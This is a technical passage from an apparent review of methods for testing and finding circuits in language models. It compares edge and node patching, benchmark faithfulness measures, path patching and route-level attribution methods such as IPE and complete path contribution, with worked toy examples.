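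The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores, partly because some ratios are enormous. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000% on that prompt. Miller and colleagues saw outliers of this size and larger. Even the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on most individual sentences.

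Edge tests don't always give higher scores than node tests. On the Docstring task, where a small model documents Python functions, the score is how often the model ranks the right variable name first. The researchers who found this circuit specified its edges and token positions, but tested only its nodes, at all positions, using replacement values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues report that an edge test with the same kind of replacement would have made the researchers less confident in their circuit, while an edge test using average values would have made them more confident.

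Scores also dropped when the tests kept only the token positions that the Docstring circuit specifies. This suggests that the circuit's heads are important at other positions too, where the original test had left them intact.

A third circuit shows how much the replacement value can matter even when every test uses edges. It covers how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues overwrote the whole model with averages, its accuracy was about one third, no better than guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values promote a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in that test. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

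Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit specified by edges should be tested by its edges, and that one specified by token positions should be tested at those positions. For the other choices, they think there is often no single correct method, and they ask researchers to say exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform.

### Comparing circuits of the same size

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares search methods across several models and tasks. A larger circuit can more easily match the full model, so a fair comparison needs a common measure of size. Mueller and colleagues measure size in edges and count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only a fraction of the entries in a module's output vector, each of the module's outgoing edges counts as that fraction of an edge.

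Under this rule, the seven heads from the indirect object circuit have 717 outgoing edges, or 2.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. The 15 edges that connect them to each other and to the output make up 0.05% of the model's edges.

The benchmark builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes the faithfulness of each as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

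where $m$ is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with everything corrupted. A circuit with $f = 0$ recovers nothing, and one with $f = 1$ matches the full model. The distance measure is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(k)\right| dk$$

where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit. Zero is best. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 38% of the edges and everything above that would score 0.38. Because of the absolute value, recovering 120% counts as badly as recovering 80%, so a method gains nothing by leaving out edges that oppose the answer. (A companion measure rewards methods that find only the helpful parts.)

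These are some of the distances in the 2025 paper. ARC Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

| Search method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution, averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
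| Edge attribution, averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |

Gradient-based edge methods did far better than node methods. On the science questions, node attribution was hardly better than choosing edges at random.

Part of this gap comes from the size rule. At the smallest size, a circuit in GPT-2 small can have at most 32 edges. A head in the eleventh layer has 39 outgoing edges and earlier heads have more, so a node circuit of this size can't include any head from the first eleven layers. Mueller and colleagues think that node circuits probably do poorly because each node counts as so many edges.

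We can roughly estimate how much the size rule explains. A generous node circuit for the indirect object task would include the embedding, all 12 MLPs and the 13 heads in the main groups described earlier. Under the rule, this circuit contains at most 6,070 edges, or 19% of the total. If it matched the model perfectly and every smaller circuit recovered nothing, the distance would be about 0.19. Node attribution scored 0.38, so on these assumptions the rule accounts for at most half of its distance. Averaging the gradients lowered the distance to 0.27 with the same rule, which suggests that some of the rest came from choosing the wrong nodes.

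The rule is reasonable if the question is how few connections are enough, because a node circuit leaves all those connections open. Someone who wants to know how few modules they have to study might prefer to count modules, and seven heads are fewer than 15 edges. The benchmark doesn't count modules, so its results don't show that edge circuits are easier to understand.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit for the indirect object task, so they could check the chosen edges directly. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Edge attribution scored 0.73, node attribution 0.30, and a random ranking 0.44. This measure doesn't depend on circuit size, but it still disadvantages node methods if every edge out of a module gets the module's score.

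### Why exact edge patching did not always win

Exact edge patching measures what edge attribution estimates, but it did not always find better circuits. It had the smallest distance for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For Qwen-2.5, it did much worse than the estimates, and it scored only 0.28 on the model with the known circuit.

Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching takes so long that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also tests each edge alone, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. For example, redundant edges each score 0, so a circuit built from these scores leaves them all out and loses the behaviour.

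The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because edge attribution also scores every edge separately. Averaging the gradients may help, since the blended inputs change all the modules together, so the scores reflect some of the damage elsewhere. But considering edges together doesn't guarantee a better circuit. The benchmark includes a method that learns a mask over many edges jointly, and it did well on the indirect object task, with a distance of 0.03 for both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. On simple multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, however, its distance was 0.20, compared with 0.07 for edge attribution.

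A good score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a method finds good small circuits. The integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC to edge attribution with averaged gradients on a copying task in five Pythia models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits contained about 3% to 12% of the edges and answered 88% to 96% of the prompts correctly. Attribution circuits of the same size answered only 2% to 15% correctly, probably because the highest-scoring edges are chosen independently and need not form connected routes from the input to the output.

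### Do different edges mean a different mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Each prompt contained five random words, then a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of the five models in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

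The circuits differed between bands, but this may not mean that the bands use different circuits, because repeated searches within one band also gave quite different ones. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. But in Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three searches within a band, and these circuits still did about equally well on each other's test prompts.

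On average, a circuit was also only two or three percentage points less accurate on the other conditions than on its own. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The researchers therefore conclude that the circuits implement the same computation despite their different edges, and call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

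In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, a difference not visible in the averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the rarer-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised pairing. In the six models shown to use different modules for the two rules, the circuits differed in both edges and performance.

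Node tests would have hidden much of this. The researchers first tested the circuit by keeping only the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then kept every outgoing edge of any module that had at least one of those edges, which they call source-level evaluation and which is in effect a node test. Accuracy was higher than in the edge test for every model, by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

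Those large gaps come from testing only the shared edges, which form an incomplete circuit. Pythia-1.4B's full circuits reached an average accuracy of 0.88 in the edge test, so a node test could have scored at most 0.12 higher. The gap also has the opposite sign to the one Miller and colleagues found for the indirect object circuit, because the edges missing from the shared core help with copying, while those missing from the indirect object circuit hurt performance on balance.

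Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied node circuits whose nodes were either whole heads and MLPs or single MLP neurons. Using six tasks and five models, they tested whether the same nodes recur across examples of a task, and whether removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than on others.

With heads and MLPs as nodes, the circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to their task. When each example's circuit was its highest-scoring 10% of nodes, the nodes that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up 89% of that circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

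Neurons showed the reverse pattern. Recurring neurons typically made up only 4% of each example's circuit, while removing a task's own circuit reduced performance by 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. These figures come from attribution with averaged gradients, and relevance patching showed the same contrast.

For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and MLPs that overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. Attribution with averaged gradients found circuits that overlapped more, by 0.56, for two different tasks. Two published circuits may therefore differ because of the methods rather than the tasks.

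Li and Subramani select nodes and include the connections between them in the circuit, without comparing nodes with edges. Two tasks could use the same MLP but rely on different edges out of it, and removing the whole MLP would then damage both. So their results don't rule out task-specific connections between shared modules. A researcher could test for such connections by cutting the edges one task relies on, leaving the modules' other edges intact, and measuring the damage to both tasks.

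## When is a single edge still too coarse?

A single edge is too coarse when a claim depends on where information goes after the receiver, or on how it reached the sender. In the linear three-module network, for example, the effect of 2 for A→B is the sum of 4 along A→B→output and −2 along A→B→C→output. The edge's score doesn't show that the two routes oppose each other.

### One copy of a module for each route

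The general form of path patching by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separates such routes by giving each reader of a module its own copy of that module and everything before it, which turns the network into a tree. In our network, the output reads one copy each of A, B and C. That copy of B reads its own A. C reads its own A and its own B, and this second B reads another A. The tree therefore has four copies of A, two of B and one of C, and each copy of A begins a different route.

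If we give each copy of A its own input, the network becomes

$$y = x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5x_3 - x_4$$

where the terms stand for A→output, A→B→output, A→C→output and A→B→C→output. With every input at 2, the output is 3 as before. Setting only $x_2$ to 0 gives the effect of 4, setting only $x_4$ to 0 gives the effect of −2, and patching the edge A→B sets both to 0.

Adding a fourth module that takes input from the other three would double the number of routes, because every existing route could go either straight to the output or through the new module first. In GPT-2 small, a route can pass through one of a layer's 12 heads or none of them, and then through the MLP or not. That makes 26 choices per layer, or $26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$ routes. A single edge from a head in the sixth layer to a head in the seventh belongs to about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ of them. These counts don't separate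 queries, keys and values, or token positions.

Testing one hypothesis doesn't require building the whole tree. If all the corrupted routes use the same replacement input, many of the copies compute the same thing, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' software stores these results instead of recomputing them.

### Which claims edge patching can test

Edge patching can separate the two routes in our network if we choose different edges. B→output and B→C are each used by only one route, so patching them gives the route effects of 4 and −2 directly. In a larger network, most routes share every edge with other routes, but we can still isolate any single route by running the network on the corrupted input and putting clean values on every edge outside the route. For A→B→output, B reads 0 and writes 0, C reads its clean inputs and writes −3, and the final sum is $2 + 0 - 3 = -1$.

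*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) uses a related test called chained path patching. To check a chain A→B→C, it changes A, records B's resulting activation, patches that activation into B, and measures the effect on C. This is stricter than testing the two edges separately, because C may use only the part of B's output that doesn't depend on A. The test can still miss a chain if the same information also reaches C another way.

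Edge patching can't test a claim about a set of routes if the test requires a module's output on two different mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs. Each module computes its output once in a patched run, so an edge can carry only that output or the one saved from the other run. Edge patching can still test any claim in which a module receives the same input on every route through it, including any claim that simply lists edges.

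For example, suppose a module M reads from P and Q, squares the sum, and sends the result to both the final output and another module, R. P writes 3 and Q writes 1 in the clean run, and both write 0 in the corrupted run. A researcher claims that P matters only through M→output and Q only through M→R. Testing this requires M to send $3^2 = 9$ to the output and $1^2 = 1$ to R. Edge patching has to keep all four edges, which also carry the two routes that the claim rules out, P→M→R and Q→M→output, so M sends $4^2 = 16$ to both.

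### Testing an explanation of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues needed this finer resolution to study how induction heads continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the simplest explanation, a previous token head records at the first "athan" that the token before it was "N". An induction head at the second "N" then attends to "athan", because it came after an earlier "N", and copies it.

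This explanation was tested in a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The model was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the test used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 pages left out of training. One first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads.

A hypothesis here is a list of routes into the induction heads that are supposed to matter. The researchers fed a different, randomly chosen text to all the other routes through those heads and measured the absolute change in the loss at each token (the loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability). They then calculated

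$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean change with only the listed routes intact}}{\text{mean change with no routes intact}}$$

Corrupting every route through the induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average, so a hypothesis that explains 64.1% of that change leaves about 0.25 unexplained.

The initial hypotheses were that the value and query inputs use only the token embedding at their own position, and that the key input uses only the previous token head. The results were poor, especially when the researchers tested all three together. They then noticed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own token. Such a head writes a transformed copy of that token into the stream, and the induction heads could be reading the copy as well as the original. So in the positional hypotheses, the researchers added routes from the token through each of the eight first-layer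 heads to the value and query inputs. For the key input, they added such routes from the preceding token and dropped those from earlier tokens.

| Input to the induction heads | Initial hypothesis | Positional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Ordinary edge patching couldn't have tested the combined positional hypothesis. The hypothesis requires that, at the same position, the value input receive a first-layer head's output with only the current token intact, while the key input receives that head's output with the preceding token intact. Adding the whole edge from each first-layer head would also have included information from every other token.

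The key hypothesis barely improved, which suggested that tokens further back also matter. Allowing the keys and queries to use the last three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%. The researchers then looked at individual tokens where the hypothesis failed and found that one induction head also seemed to promote words that had appeared before, whether or not they continued a repeated pattern. Adding routes that would let it do so raised the score to 73.5%.

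A rising score is weak evidence by itself, because a hypothesis that lists every route scores 100% by definition. The more informative result is that adding a modest number of routes closed much of the gap and pointed to a second behaviour in a head that, under the simple explanation, does only induction.

### Searching for whole routes

The induction study depended on people inspecting attention patterns and proposing routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, automated the search. IPE stands for "isolating path effects", and it works by passing a change along one route while every other input to the modules stays clean. If the output of A changes by $\Delta_a$, the output of B changes by

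$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is B's clean input and $f_b$ is the function B computes. The method then adds $\Delta_b$ to the clean input of the next module on the route, and so on up to the final sum. For A→B→C→output in the linear network, the changes are −2, −4 and 2, so the output rises from 3 to 5. Only the modules on the route have to run again.

There are too many possible routes for IPE to try them all. It starts at the logits and extends partial routes backwards, one module at a time, dropping any whose effect falls below a threshold. This pruning assumes that a complete route contributes no more than the partial route it extends, which isn't true when routes cancel. Suppose C writes $b - 2a$, which is $4 - 4 = 0$ in the clean run. The partial route C→output then scores 0 and is dropped, although A→C→output has an effect of −4 and A→B→C→output has an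 effect of 4.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the routes that Brunello and colleagues found included 97.5% of the modules in the hand-made circuit (excluding its negative name movers) but only 47.6% of its edges. Extra modules or edges in the routes don't lower these figures.

The method did well on the MIB benchmark for the same model and task. Its distance from the full model was 0.02, the same as for exact edge patching. On the companion measure for helpful parts, it scored 2.24, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the competition, which combined four edge methods, scored 2.43. The method's distance rose from 0.02 to 0.28 when Brunello and colleagues removed the routes' contributions instead of replacing them with values from another input.

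IPE did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Its distances were 0.57 on the indirect object task and 0.54 on multiple-choice questions, while edge attribution with gradients averaged between activations scored 0.01 and 0.05. Qwen-2.5 has 24 layers of 14 heads, which makes about $10^{35}$ routes. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges because different routes often shared the same ones. Lowering the threshold would help, but computation grows exponentially as the threshold falls. They consider the current method unsuitable for much larger models. Arad and colleagues did not compare the running times of the competition's methods.

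The benchmark also can't show whether knowing the routes is useful. It ranks edges or nodes, so Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by adding up the scores of its routes. In a linear network, this sum equals the edge's own effect. For A→B, it is $4 - 2 = 2$, which doesn't show that the edge has two routes with opposing effects.

### Separate paths for separate skills

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the paths responsible for a single skill. They argue that circuits found on ordinary text also contain connections for other skills, because most sentences require several at once.

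MLPs make it hard to separate routes because they respond to the sum of their inputs. Chen and colleagues split this response into a part for each input and a correction:

$$\text{mlp}(u + v) = \text{mlp}(u) + \text{mlp}(v) + \text{correction}$$

where $u$ comes from the attention heads and $v$ is the rest of the stream. The equation is always exact because the correction is whatever remains, but sometimes that is everything. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, z - 3)$, and $u$ and $v$ are both 2. The neuron writes 1 when it reads their sum and 0 when it reads either alone, so its whole output is in the correction. The skill paths leave the corrections out, and so they can miss effects that need two inputs together.

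To find the paths, Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small for every ten text samples. They repeated this for two altered versions of each text, one with the same background but without the skill, and one with only the last token. They assigned a path to the skill if it often appeared in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the other two. A path's score therefore measures how often it appears, not how much corrupting it changes the output.

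Chen and colleagues studied three skills: using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning, which means following a pattern set by examples in the prompt. Removing the paths for any one skill left at most 8% of the model's original predictions intact, while removing 500 random paths left 18% to 30%. But removing one skill's paths damaged the other skills about as badly. They think complex skills contain simpler ones, which would explain the damage to other skills. The same damage would also occur if these paths were important for predicting text in general. Removing the paths and testing an unrelated task could distinguish the two explanations.

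The overlaps between the paths are better evidence that they reflect specific skills. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also appeared in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for the ACDC circuits the paths came from. As a check, Chen and colleagues used a task that involves completing a range of years with a later year, which should need the previous-token skill but not induction. The paths for this task shared 68% of their edges with the previous-token paths and 13% with the induction paths.

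This method also requires a lot of compute, because the graph has about 45,000 edges between components and the search has to run again for every ten samples and each altered text. Researchers can't use a faithfulness test to check the result, because the paths for one skill aren't supposed to reproduce the full output.

### Route scores that add up

Testing routes one at a time doesn't get rid of interactions. In the network where C writes a nonzero value only when $a + b$ is below 5, the separate effects of A's four routes added up to 2, but node A had an effect of 1. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, define route scores that do add up. They multiply the slopes along a route and average the product as the input moves from a baseline to its clean value. For A→B→C→output, the score is

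$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the clean input, and each partial derivative covers only the direct connection. With the corrupted input as the baseline, C is active for five sixths of the way. The four routes then score 2, 4, −1.67 and −3.33, which add up to 1. The two routes through A→B add up to 0.67, the same score that EAP-IG gives this edge with many steps, so these scores also needn't match the result of any one patch.

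Liu and colleagues used these scores to show that a near-zero edge score can't distinguish an edge whose strong routes cancel from one whose routes are all weak. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they picked a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". Its 16,384 onward routes included strong positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled. Many of the neuron's edges to the next layer also had almost no net effect, some because strong routes cancelled and others because all their routes were weak.

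Liu and colleagues' search for the strongest routes also avoids IPE's problem with cancellation. For each partial route, the search calculates an upper limit on the score of any route that could complete it, and it always extends the partial route with the highest limit. It can stop when no unfinished route could beat those it has already found. On a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ routes, the search ran in reasonable time on a laptop. Liu and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not on language models, so its speed there is unknown.

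Finer scores don't necessarily leave less to interpret. In the digit network, Liu and colleagues needed similar numbers of routes and later neurons to reconstruct the neuron's behaviour. The fraction of its routes they needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons, but there are 128 times as many routes as neurons in the next layer.

Dividing edges into routes may not help if the problem is a backup module. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead scores sets of attention heads together while holding some later heads at their clean values. A simpler compromise is to keep the edge scores but build the circuit from complete routes, as *MINAR* (2026) does. Every edge in the circuit then lies on a connected route from input to output, which is not guaranteed when selecting the highest-scoring edges.

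Exact route tests also become practical once an edge search has reduced the graph to a few edges. In the indirect object circuit, 15 edges connect the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers and the name movers to the logits. These edges form only 12 routes, so testing each route takes 12 patched runs per pair of sentences.
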